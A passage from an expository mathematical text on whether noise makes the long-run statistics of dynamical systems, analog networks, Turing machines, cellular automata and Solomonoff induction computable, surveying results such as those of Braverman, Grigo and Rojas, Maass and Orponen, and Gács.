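A trajectory that starts at a covered point never returns to it, and an invariant measure can't give positive probability to a region that trajectories leave for good. So all of its probability lies on uncovered points. If a program could compute the measure, it could also find smaller and smaller nested intervals, each with positive probability. These would converge to an uncovered computable number, but every computable number is covered. The halting problem arises in the covering, because a point that is uncovered after a billion steps may still be covered later.

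This also happens with rules that are not contrived, such as those in the family f(x) = ax(1 − x), which includes the first example in this section. Rojas and Yampolsky (2025) show in *Ulam meets Turing* that for certain computable values of a, almost every trajectory has the same long-run statistics, yet computing them is as hard as solving the halting problem.

Such a rule has infinitely many periodic orbits, cycles that a trajectory repeats forever if it starts exactly on one. Rojas and Yampolsky pair these cycles and choose the parameter a so that a typical trajectory spends a share 2⁻ⁿ of its time near the nth pair, near the second cycle if Turing machine n halts and near the first if it does not. To compute a, a program starts with a range of values that would be right if no machine ever halted. Whenever a machine halts, the program moves to a smaller range inside the current one, at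 most half as wide, in which the corresponding share has switched cycles. The digits of a therefore settle at a known rate, but the statistics do not, because a change to the millionth digit may move half of the trajectory's time from one cycle to another.

Rojas and Yampolsky conclude that Monte Carlo simulation, which averages over many simulated trajectories, fails on these systems. With exact arithmetic the averages would still converge, but no program could compute how long the simulations need to run. These values of a are rare within the family, and it is not known whether such behaviour is common in systems with more dimensions.

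Some questions about the invariant measures of exact systems are easier. Gayral and Hoyrup (2026) prove in *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* that, under several conditions, a program can compute the largest long-run average that a given function can have across all invariant measures. The rule T shows why conditions are needed. Its invariant measures are all the distributions on the interval from h to 1, so the largest average of the state is 1, but the smallest is h.

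### Noise at every step

In the noisy system, each step applies the rule T to the state and then adds a random displacement drawn uniformly between −σ and σ. If the displacement would carry the state outside the interval, the state reflects off the end it would have crossed.

A program that halts at step k changes T by less than 2⁻ᵏ. Without noise, even a change this small eventually carries the state to the new resting point, because it pushes in the same direction at every step. With noise, the state wanders across the whole interval in roughly 1/σ² steps, and in that time the pushes add up to only about 2⁻ᵏ/σ². With σ = 0.01, programs that halt after step 40 change the long-run probabilities by less than one part in ten million. To compute the probabilities to that accuracy, we can run the procedure for 40 steps and ignore programs that are still running.

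However, the noisy answer does not approximate the exact one. Above h the rule leaves the state unchanged, so the noise spreads it evenly there. As σ shrinks, the long-run distribution approaches the uniform distribution from h to 1, whereas the exact system ends up at h if it starts below h. The limiting distribution is also uncomputable, because its lower end, h, is uncomputable.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2018), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, prove that noise makes the statistics computable in general. In their model the state jumps from x to f(x) and then scatters around f(x). The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. If P(A | x) is the probability that the state lands in the region A after starting at x, a measure μ is invariant when

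$$\mu(A) = \int P(A \mid x)\, d\mu(x) \quad \text{for every region } A$$

The paper's Theorem A applies to a computable rule on a bounded, closed region of d-dimensional space, with noise spread evenly over a ball of radius σ. For almost every σ, all the ergodic measures of the noisy system are computable. The result also holds for other noise with a computable distribution and a density.

The proof first bounds the number of ergodic measures. The noise scatters every state over a ball of radius σ, so the region that an ergodic measure occupies must contain such a ball. Only finitely many of these regions fit into a bounded space without overlapping. On a circle of circumference 1 with σ = 0.01, for example, there can be at most 50.

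To find the regions, a program then divides the space into small cells. For each cell, it works out which cells the state can definitely reach and which it can possibly reach, given the limited accuracy of the calculation. The definite moves show groups of cells in which the state can circulate forever. If the possible moves never lead from one group to another, the program has found all the regions. Otherwise, it tries again with smaller cells.

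Each region has exactly one invariant measure, and a result of Galatolo and colleagues shows how to compute an invariant measure when it is unique. The program goes through all distributions on the region at a coarse resolution, discards those that clearly change after one step, and repeats this at finer and finer resolutions. The remaining candidates converge to the invariant measure. Without noise, this search can run forever without singling out a measure, as it would for the rule T, because it would never discard any distribution between h and 1.

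### Why the theorem says "almost every"

Suppose a rule sends every state below 0.4 to 0.25 and every state above 0.6 to 0.75, and interpolates linearly in between. If σ is at most 0.15, a state on the left always lands between 0.1 and 0.4, so it stays on the left, and there are two ergodic measures, one on each side. If σ is slightly greater than 0.15, a run of displacements to the right will eventually carry the state across, and there is only one ergodic measure.

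When σ is exactly 0.15, the two sides are still separate, but with no margin. The program cannot rule out, at any cell size, that the state lands just beyond 0.4 and escapes, so it keeps refining the cells forever. The step function presents the same difficulty at zero.

More noise can merge regions but never create new ones, so the number of ergodic measures never increases as σ grows. Because it is a whole number, it can change at no more than countably many values of σ, and Braverman and colleagues show that their algorithm works at all the others. If σ were drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing one of the exceptional values would be zero.

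The measures may be computable even at an exceptional value. In the example, they are the uniform distributions from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9. A program told roughly where each region lies could search each one separately, without first finding out how many there are. This may be why *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) states the result without "almost every".

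### How long the computation takes

The search in the proof of Theorem A is extremely slow. The 2018 paper therefore adds two theorems about running time for noisy systems with a single invariant measure.

If a program can compute the rule f in polynomial time, then by Theorem B the invariant measure can be computed to accuracy δ in time polynomial in 1/δ. The method divides the space into cells, computes the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell, and finds the distribution that these transitions leave unchanged. Higher accuracy requires smaller cells, so each extra decimal digit multiplies the running time by a constant factor. If that factor is ten or more, computing twenty digits is infeasible.

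Theorem C is much stronger, but it requires a rule that is easy to integrate and noise with a bell-curve or similarly smooth density. Once δ is below the noise level, the running time is polynomial in the number of digits. The noise makes the density of the state so smooth that a Taylor series approximates it well on any interval somewhat shorter than σ. The program can therefore keep the same cells and add terms to each series, and each new term reduces the error by a constant factor. Braverman and colleagues describe the behaviour at these small scales as governed by the noise, which is easy to predict, rather than by the rule.

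However, the running time in Theorem C also contains a factor that depends on σ and the system, and it can be enormous. Suppose the rule with two sides now has bell-curve noise of size σ = 0.01. This noise has no maximum size, so the state can cross from one side to the other and there is only one invariant measure. But a crossing needs at least one displacement of more than 15σ, which has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ at each step, so in practice a simulation would never produce one. The invariant measure gives each side a probability of 1/2, which is correct over an endless run but useless as a forecast for an agent that has just seen the state on the left.

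### How much a noisy system can remember

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas use memory to describe how much a system can still compute if noise prevents it from solving the halting problem. They define memory as the largest amount of information that the state at one step can carry about the state at the next. On an interval or circle of length 1 with noise of size σ, about 1/σ states remain distinguishable after a step, so the memory is about log₂(1/σ) bits. In d dimensions, about (1/σ)ᵈ states remain distinguishable, so the memory is d times as large.

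Suppose a circle of circumference 1 has bell-curve noise of size σ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. The exact bound on the memory is log₂(1/σ) minus about 2.05 bits, because states closer together than about 4σ are hard to tell apart. This gives about 18 bits. A deterministic machine with that much memory has about 254,000 possible configurations, so it must halt or repeat itself within that many steps, and running it that long settles whether it halts.

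Greater precision increases the memory very slowly, as the following figures for a circle one metre around show.

| Size of the noise | Comparable to | Distinguishable states, at most | Memory, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | A fingertip | 24 | 5 bits |
| 1 micrometre (σ ≈ 2⁻²⁰) | A bacterium | 254,000 | 18 bits |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres | An atom | 2.4 billion | 31 bits |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | The Planck length | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | 114 bits |

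The same paper proposes the Space-Bounded Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a physical system with s bits of memory can only perform computations that need an amount of memory polynomial in s, even if it runs forever. The paper also asserts that predicting the long-run behaviour of such a system takes little memory. Neither claim is a theorem about all systems, and the second needs an extra condition on the noise. Suppose the rule sends every state to 1/2, and the noise then spreads it evenly over an interval whose width h is an uncomputable number. The next state does not depend on the current one, so the system has no memory, but its invariant measure is uncomputable because h is. Theorem A excludes this case by requiring computable noise.

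For bell-curve noise, Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2018), in *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, prove bounds that nearly match. If the rule is smooth enough and easy to compute, a program can find the invariant measure to accuracy δ using an amount of memory polynomial in

$$\log \frac{1}{\sigma} + \log\log \frac{1}{\delta}$$

The second term is tiny because the program writes out its answer digit by digit and only has to remember which digit it has reached. The hard part is that the system may take around exp(1/σ²) steps to settle down. The program represents one step as a matrix, which it would have to raise to a power of that size. Repeated squaring would need too much memory, so the paper replaces the power with a much lower-degree polynomial in the matrix that gives almost the same result.

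To show that no program can use much less, the paper builds a Turing machine into a noisy interval. For a machine with S possible configurations, it divides the interval into 2S² cells. Each cell in the left half stands for one configuration and one reading of a clock that counts up to S. The rule follows the machine's steps by moving the state from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next, and σ is small enough that the noise almost never carries the state into the wrong cell. The computation restarts immediately if the machine rejects its input or the clock runs out, but if the machine accepts, the state first travels through all the cells in the right half.

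In the long run, the state spends more than a third of its time in the right half if the machine accepts, and almost none if it doesn't. Even a rough estimate of the invariant measure is therefore enough to tell whether the machine accepts, so computing the measure must take about as much memory as running the machine. Since S is about 2 to the power of the machine's memory, that memory is proportional to log(1/σ). A system with a fixed amount of noise can therefore still compute, but its power is limited, and an agent could use that limit to decide which hypotheses about the system are worth considering.

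### Certified results for real systems

Galatolo, Lopez Vereau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient computation of stationary measures and the Lyapunov landscape*, turn the idea behind Theorem C into a practical method. They study rules on the interval from −1 to 1, with the ends joined so that a state pushed out at one end comes back in at the other, and with bell-curve noise. Their program describes the density of the state as a sum of waves. At each step, the noise multiplies the height of the jth wave by

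$$e^{-\pi^2 \sigma^2 j^2 / 2}$$

This damping also kept a noisy thermometer from detecting the late-halting programs. For σ = 1/16, the smallest noise in their main calculations, it shrinks the 128th wave by a factor of about 10¹³⁷. The program can therefore drop every later wave, which leaves a matrix with 257 rows.

The program must still prove that the result is close to the true density. To do this, it checks how quickly repeated steps of the reduced system shrink the difference between any two distributions. An explicit formula combines this rate with the errors from the missing waves and from rounding to give a guaranteed bound on the distance to the true density. Because the program checks the rate by calculation, nobody has to prove in advance that the particular rule behaves well.

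The paper applies the method to the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A positive value indicates chaos, while a negative one means nearby trajectories come together if the same noise acts on both. For the rule f(x) = 1 − 2|x|³·⁵, the exponent is 0.0477 when σ = 0.2 and −0.0956 when σ = 0.4, so more noise makes the system more orderly. Researchers first saw this effect in a 1983 simulation of a chemical reaction, but a rigorous proof for that model appeared only recently. The method computes each exponent to 15 guaranteed digits in about half a second on a single thread of a desktop processor, which is fast enough to map more than a million combinations of rule and noise.

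These noise levels are high, though. With σ = 1/16, the state carries at most three bits from one step to the next. For σ = 2⁻²⁰, the same accuracy would require nearly three million waves and a matrix with more than 30 trillion entries. So noisy statistics can be easy to compute in practice, at least in one dimension and when the noise leaves the system little memory.

### The conjecture about finite-dimensional systems

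Theorem A is about invariant measures, but Braverman, Grigo and Rojas make a much broader conjecture: "In finite-dimensional systems non-computable phenomena are not robust." They restrict it to finite dimensions because an ordinary computer works reliably despite noise and, with unlimited storage, could run any program. They count a computer with unlimited storage as infinite-dimensional. The known uncomputable examples on bounded, finite-dimensional spaces fit the conjecture because they depend on fine structure that a little noise destroys.

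On unbounded spaces there is a counterexample, at least for errors that never exceed a fixed size. It concerns a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a system approaches a given resting point. In *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems*, Graça and Zhong (2023) construct a smooth, computable rule in three dimensions whose basin is uncomputable and remains so under every sufficiently small change to the rule.

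Their rule simulates a Turing machine whose configurations are points with whole-number coordinates. If a state is within 1/4 of such a point, the next step lands even closer to the correct next configuration. Small errors therefore don't build up, whether they come from a slightly altered rule or from random displacements of limited size. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so it would eventually produce an error too large to correct. The coordinates can be arbitrarily large, so the tape can be arbitrarily long and the system has infinitely many distinguishable states.

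The conjecture therefore also needs the condition that the space is bounded. With that condition, Theorem A settles it for the long-run statistics of systems that move in discrete steps. For systems that move continuously in time, Graça and Zhong show that a single program can compute basins of attraction, rather than long-run statistics, without any noise. The program works for all flows on a bounded region of the plane that keep their overall pattern under every sufficiently small change to the rule. Any other flow on such a region can be turned into one of these by an arbitrarily small change.

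The conjecture also depends on σ being fixed in advance. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes earlier work that calls a computation robust if it succeeds whenever the noise is small enough, with no specified noise level. Under that definition, finite-dimensional systems can decide the same yes-or-no questions as ordinary programs. This agrees with the memory bound. log(1/σ) grows without limit as σ shrinks, so small enough noise can leave the memory a longer computation needs.

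## What a noisy machine can still compute

Noise in the agent's own hardware, like noise in its measurements or in the world, could limit what the agent can compute. With memory of a fixed size, noise leaves even very powerful idealized machines with only finitely many distinguishable states. But if the hardware can keep adding parts, redundancy can protect a computation of any length, and the halting problem applies again.

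### Analog neural networks

A recurrent neural network is a set of units connected to each other. At each step, every unit takes a weighted sum of the other units' outputs and the current input symbol, then applies a function that keeps the result between fixed limits. An analog network stores these outputs as real numbers, so a single unit could in principle hold infinitely many digits.

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network with rational weights can use those digits to run any program. A unit can hold a string of bits as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The string 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or about 0.484. Dividing by 4 and adding 1/4 or 3/4 puts a new bit at the front. Multiplying by 4 moves the front digit to the left of the point, where the network can read and remove it. Two such units can represent the two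 halves of a Turing machine's tape, which lets the network simulate this standard model of a computer with unlimited storage.

With arbitrary real weights, a network can compute things that no program can. One weight could be the number h, whose base-4 digits record which programs halt, and the network could determine whether program n halts by shifting n digits. More generally, the digits of a weight could encode a yes or no for every string of bits. A network can therefore recognize any set of strings, though reading the entries for strings of length n takes exponentially many steps because they take up about 2ⁿ digits.

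Each multiplication by 4 also multiplies any error by 4. If a unit's output has noise of size σ = 2⁻²⁰, the error is as large as the signal after ten shifts, so the network can read only about the first ten digits. It could load the weight again and average the readings, but it would have to store the running average in units with the same noise.

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen prove that a general class of noisy systems can recognize only regular sets of strings, which are the sets a finite automaton can recognize. Each system has a state in a bounded region of d-dimensional space. At each step, a function moves the state in a way that depends on the input symbol, and noise with a reasonably smooth density then scatters it. Here, a system recognizes a set with margin ρ if it accepts each string in the set with probability at least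 1/2 + ρ and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ρ. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether it contains as many 1s as 0s, because the difference it would have to track has no upper limit.

The proof uses the probability density of the state after each possible input. The noise smooths all these densities to the same degree, so a rough description of each one is enough. For a state on a circle of circumference 1, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01 and a margin of ρ = 1/4, we can divide the circle into 1,000 arcs and round the average density on each arc to one of 100 levels. That allows at most 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, descriptions, however long the input is.

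If two inputs lead to the same description, their probabilities of acceptance differ by less than 2ρ. Further symbols cannot move the two densities further apart, so this bound still holds after any continuation. No probability of acceptance lies strictly between 1/2 − ρ and 1/2 + ρ, so the system must accept both continued strings or reject both. A finite automaton with one state for each description therefore gives the same answers as the system. This is called a compactness argument because finitely many rough descriptions are enough to cover all the densities at any chosen accuracy.

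The theorem holds even for networks with uncomputable weights. A noisy network with the weight h can answer the first few halting questions, and so can a finite automaton with those answers built in. Noise limits how many of these questions the network can answer, but it does not provide a way to find the automaton without knowing the weights.

Maass and Orponen also show that, for every regular set of strings over two symbols, some network can still recognize the set without errors, as long as the noise never exceeds a certain size. The network's states stay in separate clusters because the noise is too small to move a state from one cluster to another.

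Maass and Sontag's *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* proves that a recurrent network with bell-curve noise, which has no maximum size, cannot even recognize the set of strings that begin with 0. At every step, the next state has some chance c, the same for all states and symbols, of being drawn from one fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the past. The chance that no such draw occurs in r steps is (1 − c)ʳ. Once this is less than 2ρ, symbols read more than r steps ago cannot affect the answer. With c = 0.01 and ρ = 1/4, only the last 69 symbols matter.

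A network with bell-curve noise can therefore recognize only sets of strings in which the last few symbols determine membership, apart from a finite list of short strings. It can recognize every such set, including the set of strings that end in 0. Maass and Sontag show this with a network that passes the most recent symbols along a chain of units and has weights large enough to make the signal much stronger than the noise.

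This limit can be mild in practice because c can be tiny. If c is 10⁻⁵⁰, the theorem allows the first symbol to matter for about 7 × 10⁴⁹ steps. The theorem limits what a network can do on inputs of unlimited length, but a well-designed network could store a bit for longer than anyone would ever run it.

### Turing machines with a noisy tape

A Turing machine has a finite set of control states and a head that reads and writes one cell of the tape at a time. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, study machines in which noise affects only the part of the tape far from the head. In the n-perturbed version of a machine, any symbols more than n cells from the head may change to any others before each step. The perturbed machine accepts an input if at least one sequence of changes leads it to accept, so the changes are not treated as random. As n grows,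 the noise is confined to cells further from the head and has less effect.

For any fixed n, the perturbed machine has finitely many relevant configurations. Each consists of the control state and the 2n + 1 symbols around the head, because the symbols farther away could be anything. With 10 control states, three symbols and n = 5, there are 10 × 3¹¹ = 1,771,470 configurations. When the head moves, one symbol leaves this window and an arbitrary one enters on the other side. A program can check all the possible moves and decide whether any lead to acceptance.

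Asarin and Bouajjani call a machine robust if it accepts an input exactly when all its n-perturbed versions do. A program can decide which inputs a robust machine accepts by running the exact machine while applying a finite check to each perturbed version, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the exact machine accepts, the run will eventually show it. If it never accepts, some perturbed version cannot accept either, and the check on that version will show this.

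But robustness is a strong assumption. Every machine that always stops is robust, because it uses a finite stretch of tape on each input and distant noise never reaches it. A machine that runs forever on some inputs may not be robust. For such machines, the halting problem remains undecidable under noise, but in the reverse direction from usual, since a program can confirm that the noisy machine will never halt but cannot always confirm that it will.

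To show this, Asarin and Bouajjani start with a machine that uses more and more tape whenever it does not accept. They add a new symbol, #, that the machine itself never writes. The modified machine accepts if it reads a #, and rejects wherever the original would have accepted. If the original accepts after using N cells, noise further away than that makes no difference, so the modified machine rejects. If the original runs forever, its head eventually reaches any distance, and noise may have left a # there. The inputs that the modified machine accepts however distant the noise is are therefore exactly those on which the original runs forever. This turns questions at level Σ⁰₁ of the arithmetical hierarchy into questions at level Π⁰₁, which no program can decide in general either.

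In *Noisy Turing Machines*, Asarin and Pieter Collins replaced the worst-case changes with small random ones. As the noise level tends to zero, the power of these machines rises to roughly Π⁰₂, one level further up, which is enough to decide the halting problem. But they reach that power only in the limit, and any actual machine has noise of some fixed size.

### Robust reachability

The same argument applies to systems with real-valued states. The reachability problem is to decide whether a system that starts at one point and follows a rule f ever arrives at another. Without noise, this is as hard as the halting problem, since a simple rule on a bounded region can encode a program. Asarin and Bouajjani add noise of size σ by letting the state x move to any point within σ of f(x) at each step. The system is robust if the points it can reach under every positive σ, however small, are the same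 as those it can reach without noise.

For a robust system, a program can again run two searches at once. It simulates the exact system to see whether the trajectory reaches y, and it looks for a path of possible moves to y through a grid of small cells, as in the search for ergodic measures. If noise of some size cannot carry the state to y, a fine enough grid will contain no such path.

Asarin and Bouajjani also construct a system for which this fails. Two coordinates simulate a program, and a third, the height, starts at 2 and never changes in the exact system. Any state at height 1 or below goes straight to the target. With σ = 0.001, noise that always pushes downwards can lower the state to height 1 in a little over 1,000 steps if the program is still running. If the program halts first, the trajectory ends. The target is therefore reachable under every noise level exactly when the program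 never halts, although it is never reachable in the exact system. The example depends on noise that always pushes in the worst direction, whereas the earlier theorem on invariant measures assumed random noise.

*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) extends the result that robust systems are decidable to systems that move continuously in time. It also covers hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, like a room whose heating turns on below a certain temperature. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives proof rules that can prove every true robust reachability statement about hybrid systems, with no limit on running time. However, *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) points out that no program can decide whether a given hybrid system is robust. An engineer therefore has to design for robustness or prove it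 case by case.

The kind of noise also matters. Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin found that reachability remains undecidable for hybrid systems that must accept every trajectory close to one they accept. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) proves that reachability is also undecidable, even approximately, for hybrid systems that wait a random time before each switch. Only the timing is random in these systems, and the variables still move exactly between switches. The theorem on invariant measures requires noise that scatters the whole state.

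### How much memory robust reachability needs

Decidable problems can still be very hard. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, measures this difficulty by the memory required. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

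Blanc proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a certain kind of system can reach a target box under noise of size 2^(−p). The input consists of the system, a rational starting point, the rational target box and the number p, written as p marks so that it adds p to the input's length. The system's state must move in discrete steps within a closed box with rational corners, and its rule must combine 0, 1, addition, subtraction, halving, division by three and tanh (a smooth version of the step function). The system must also be polynomially robust, meaning that, for some polynomial q, noise of size 2^(−q(n)) does not change whether the system can get from one point to another when the points take n bits to write down.

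To see why polynomial memory is enough, suppose the state is a single number and p = 20. A grid as fine as the noise has about a million cells, and a path might pass through all of them, which is too much to store. A program can instead look for a halfway cell that the system can reach from the start in half the steps, and from which it can reach the target in the other half. It then checks each half in the same way, using the same memory for both. Each of the roughly 20 rounds of halving stores a cell's 20-bit address, so a few hundred bits of working memory are enough. The upper bound also holds for other rules that a program can compute in polynomial time and that stretch small distances by a bounded factor.

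For the other direction, Blanc simulates a Turing machine that uses S cells of tape, again written in base 4 using the digits 1 and 3, so two different configurations are at least 4⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ apart. Each head move multiplies the error on one half of the tape by 4 and divides the error on the other half by 4. Because the head stays within S cells, the combined growth never exceeds a factor of 4ˢ, even over a run of exponential length. Noise of about 2⁻⁹ˢ, or about 10⁻²⁷¹ for a tape of 100 cells, is small enough for the whole run.

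The length of tape a system can simulate this way grows in proportion to log(1/σ), as does the memory bound of Braverman and colleagues. Blanc proves similar results for real-valued inputs in discrete and continuous time, using definitions of memory and difficulty adapted to real functions.

### Gács's reliable automaton

Ordinary computers gain memory by adding parts, not by measuring voltages to more decimal places. A cellular automaton is a simple model of a machine that can have any number of parts. It consists of identical cells, each holding one of finitely many symbols. At each step, all the cells update at once by the same rule, which depends only on the symbols in nearby cells. Suppose each cell has a chance η at each step of receiving a random symbol instead of the correct one.

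A finite noisy cellular automaton eventually loses all information about its initial state, as Peter Gács notes in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*. At each step, noise has a small chance of replacing every symbol. That chance shrinks exponentially with the number of cells, so a larger automaton could in principle retain information for much longer, and an infinite one might retain it forever.

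The obvious protection against noise is redundancy. If three cells hold copies of a bit and each is wrong with chance η = 0.001, the majority is wrong with a chance of only about three in a million. Over time, though, noise will create long runs of wrong symbols, which Gács calls islands. Suppose each cell in a single row takes the majority symbol among itself and its two neighbours. An island of 1s among 0s then does not shrink, because every cell in it has at least one neighbour that also holds a 1. With noise added, the row eventually loses its starting information, even if it is infinite.

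Andrei Toom's rule corrects errors on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell takes the majority symbol among itself, the cell above it and the cell to its right. At the top right corner of an island of wrong symbols, both neighbours lie outside the island, so the corner cell switches back. The island wears away from that corner, however large it is. Gács and John Reif used this rule to build a three-dimensional automaton that reliably simulates any one-dimensional one. Each plane of cells holds copies of one simulated cell, and Toom's rule keeps the copies in agreement.

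Gács proved that a single row of cells can do the same, though many researchers had expected otherwise. His rule is far more complicated. It groups the cells into colonies, and each colony uses its cells as a small computer that simulates one cell of a larger automaton of the same kind. The larger automaton forms colonies too, and so on without end. A colony stores the symbol of its simulated cell in an error-correcting code, so a few wrong cells don't corrupt it. An island that wipes out a whole colony counts as a single wrong cell at the next level, where the larger colony corrects it. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes the result as a system that continually regenerates itself by simulating itself.

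A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a single fault never ruins a colony, but two faults close together in space and time may. The chance that a colony fails is then proportional to the square of the chance that a cell does. If the constant of proportionality is a million and η = 10⁻⁸, the failure rates at the next four levels are 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻²² and 10⁻³⁸. Larger islands form only from more faults, and such combinations become rare faster than the islands grow. The noise can therefore be constant, but it has to be small, because if η were greater than one in a million, the failure rates would rise from level to level.

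To compute reliably under noise, even an automaton with infinitely many cells needs a rule that can correct errors. Such a rule must turn a right configuration and a wrong one into the same configuration, which destroys the information about which one it started from. A reversible automaton cannot do this because its every step can be run backwards. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) shows that these automata quickly lose the information they store when noise is present.

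### Undecidable questions that survive noise

Once a noisy row of cells can run any program indefinitely, its long-run behaviour can depend on whether a program halts. Marsan and Sablik (2024), in *Strong stochastic stability of cellular automata*, prove an undecidability result without Gács's construction. They call an invariant measure stable if it is a limit of invariant measures of the noisy automaton as the error rate η shrinks to zero. No program can decide from an automaton's rule whether the measure in which every cell is 0 is stable under uniform noise, where a cell that suffers an error receives each available symbol with equal probability.

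In this automaton, 0s spread quickly and erase almost everything. One special symbol can appear only through an error, and it starts a simulation of a chosen Turing machine on a blank stretch of tape, between two moving walls that keep out the 0s. If the machine halts, it writes a 0 inside the walls, and that 0 soon erases the whole region. If the machine never halts, the region keeps growing until another error destroys it or a younger region takes its place.

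A smaller η makes the seeds rarer, but the regions also grow larger before an error disturbs them, and the two effects cancel. If the machine never halts, the share of cells inside such regions stays above a positive limit as η shrinks. Marsan and Sablik calculate that this limit is at least 7/(40C), where C is the number of symbols. If the machine halts, the regions last only a fixed time, so the share of 0s approaches one.

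The theorem concerns the limit of vanishing noise. At a fixed η, noise disrupts long computations. With η = 10⁻⁶, an error usually occurs within about 160 steps among the cells that could affect a given result. A machine that needs a million steps to halt would rarely finish without such an error.

*Characterization of the set of zero-noise limits measures of perturbed cellular automata* (2024) constructs automata whose long-run statistics do not settle on a single limit as the noise level η approaches zero. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) describes an automaton that switches between retaining and losing information more than once as η increases.

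In *Undecidable quantum storage*, Douglas and Mghirbi (2026) take this much further and do not need the noise to vanish. They study circuits that store a qubit, the basic unit of quantum information. In their one-dimensional version, identical sites form a ring and follow the same local schedule, and noise affects every part of the circuit after every step, including the parts that control error correction. The circuit is fixed, and only the noise rate η varies. For each n, a program can compute a range of noise rates in which the circuit simulates a universal machine on input n. If the simulated computation halts, the circuit erases the qubit.

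The noise rate is not an input to the circuit, so the circuit has to estimate it from its own errors. In the three- and six-dimensional versions, it copies test symbols along rows of different lengths, and noise may replace a symbol on the way. If the chance of this is one in a thousand per copy, a row of 31 cells shows a replacement about 3 percent of the time and a row of 127 cells about 12 percent. The circuit can compare many such rows to find the row length that matches its noise rate, and that length determines n.

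If the computation on input n never halts, a ring of L sites stores the qubit for a time proportional to L. The recovered qubit has a fidelity of at least 15/16, where 1 is perfect and 1/2 is achievable without quantum memory. If the computation halts, the fidelity falls to nearly 1/2 after a time that does not depend on L, whatever the initial state. So no program can determine from the noise rate whether the storage time grows without limit as the ring gets larger. Rates of both kinds occur arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no threshold below which the circuit is always reliable.

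Douglas and Mghirbi present these circuits as existence proofs. The sites are very large, the noise rates are astronomically small, and the qubit must be prepared and read out without noise. Their results are consistent with the threshold theorems of quantum computing, which show that particular designs work at every sufficiently low noise rate. Their method also yields such a design for a ring if one omits the part that senses the noise rate.

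Every ring of fixed length eventually loses its qubit. A program can simulate the noisy circuit to any accuracy for any one length, but the undecidable question covers all lengths at once. Similarly, Gács's infinite row of noisy cells can run an arbitrary program forever, but a noisy row of a thousand cells cannot. Noise rules out universal computation on hardware with bounded memory, but not necessarily on hardware whose memory can grow without limit. An agent that can keep adding parts can therefore run any program reliably, though it still has no general way to tell which programs halt.

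## Solomonoff induction with noisy data and rounded predictions

A machine that keeps adding reliable parts could run every program that contributes to the Solomonoff prior M, but it could not compute M(x), because M(x) depends on which of those programs will ever print x. Noise removed a similar dependence from the thermometer readings, so noisy data or rounded predictions might remove this one.

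### Why the result about noisy measurements does not apply

Solomonoff's predictor observes bits, not real numbers. Some program prints any given string x, so M(x) is always positive and the predictor can condition on x by dividing M(x1) by M(x). Ackerman and colleagues treat universal priors as a separate subject for this reason. In their examples, the model is computable until it is conditioned on data. In Solomonoff induction, conditioning adds no uncomputability, but no program can compute M(x1) or M(x) in the first place.

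The result about noise requires a sampler that delivers its output with probability one. Feeding coin flips to the universal machine samples from M, but the machine sometimes stalls after a few bits, and an observer can't tell whether it has stalled or is just slow. Sterkenburg notes that the machines that keep printing with probability one yield exactly the computable distributions. M is not computable, so none of these machines samples from it.

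Suppose a noisy channel now flips each bit with chance η before the predictor receives it. The probability that the first received bit is a 1 becomes

$$M_\eta(1) = (1-\eta)\,M(1) + \eta\,M(0)$$

and similarly for a 0. These two equations are easy to solve for the original values. With η = 0.1, M(1) is (0.9·M_η(1) − 0.1·M_η(0))/0.8. A program that could compute the noisy probabilities could therefore compute the exact ones too. For strings of n bits, we can undo the noise one position at a time, which magnifies any error by at most 1.25ⁿ. For twenty bits that is a factor of about 87, so two more decimal digits make up for it.

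Noise does not make Solomonoff induction computable, because uncomputable information affects even the prediction of the first bit. In the thermometer example, a program that halts late affects only digits far down the expansion, which noise of a fixed size erases. In M, a program may run for a million years before printing a 1 as its first bit. Its weight depends on its length, not its running time, so it affects the prediction of that bit as much as a fast program of the same length does.

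### Putnam's diagonal argument

The basic obstacle comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 attack on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to fix by formal rules how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. In Sterkenburg's version, Putnam requires that a universal predictor's predictions converge to the right ones on every computable sequence and that a program be able to compute them, but no predictor can meet both requirements.

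For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence s one bit at a time by running p on the bits so far and adding a bit to which p assigns probability at most 1/2. A program can do this because it can compute p, so s is computable. The predictor never assigns the next bit of s a probability above 1/2, even though s contains no randomness.

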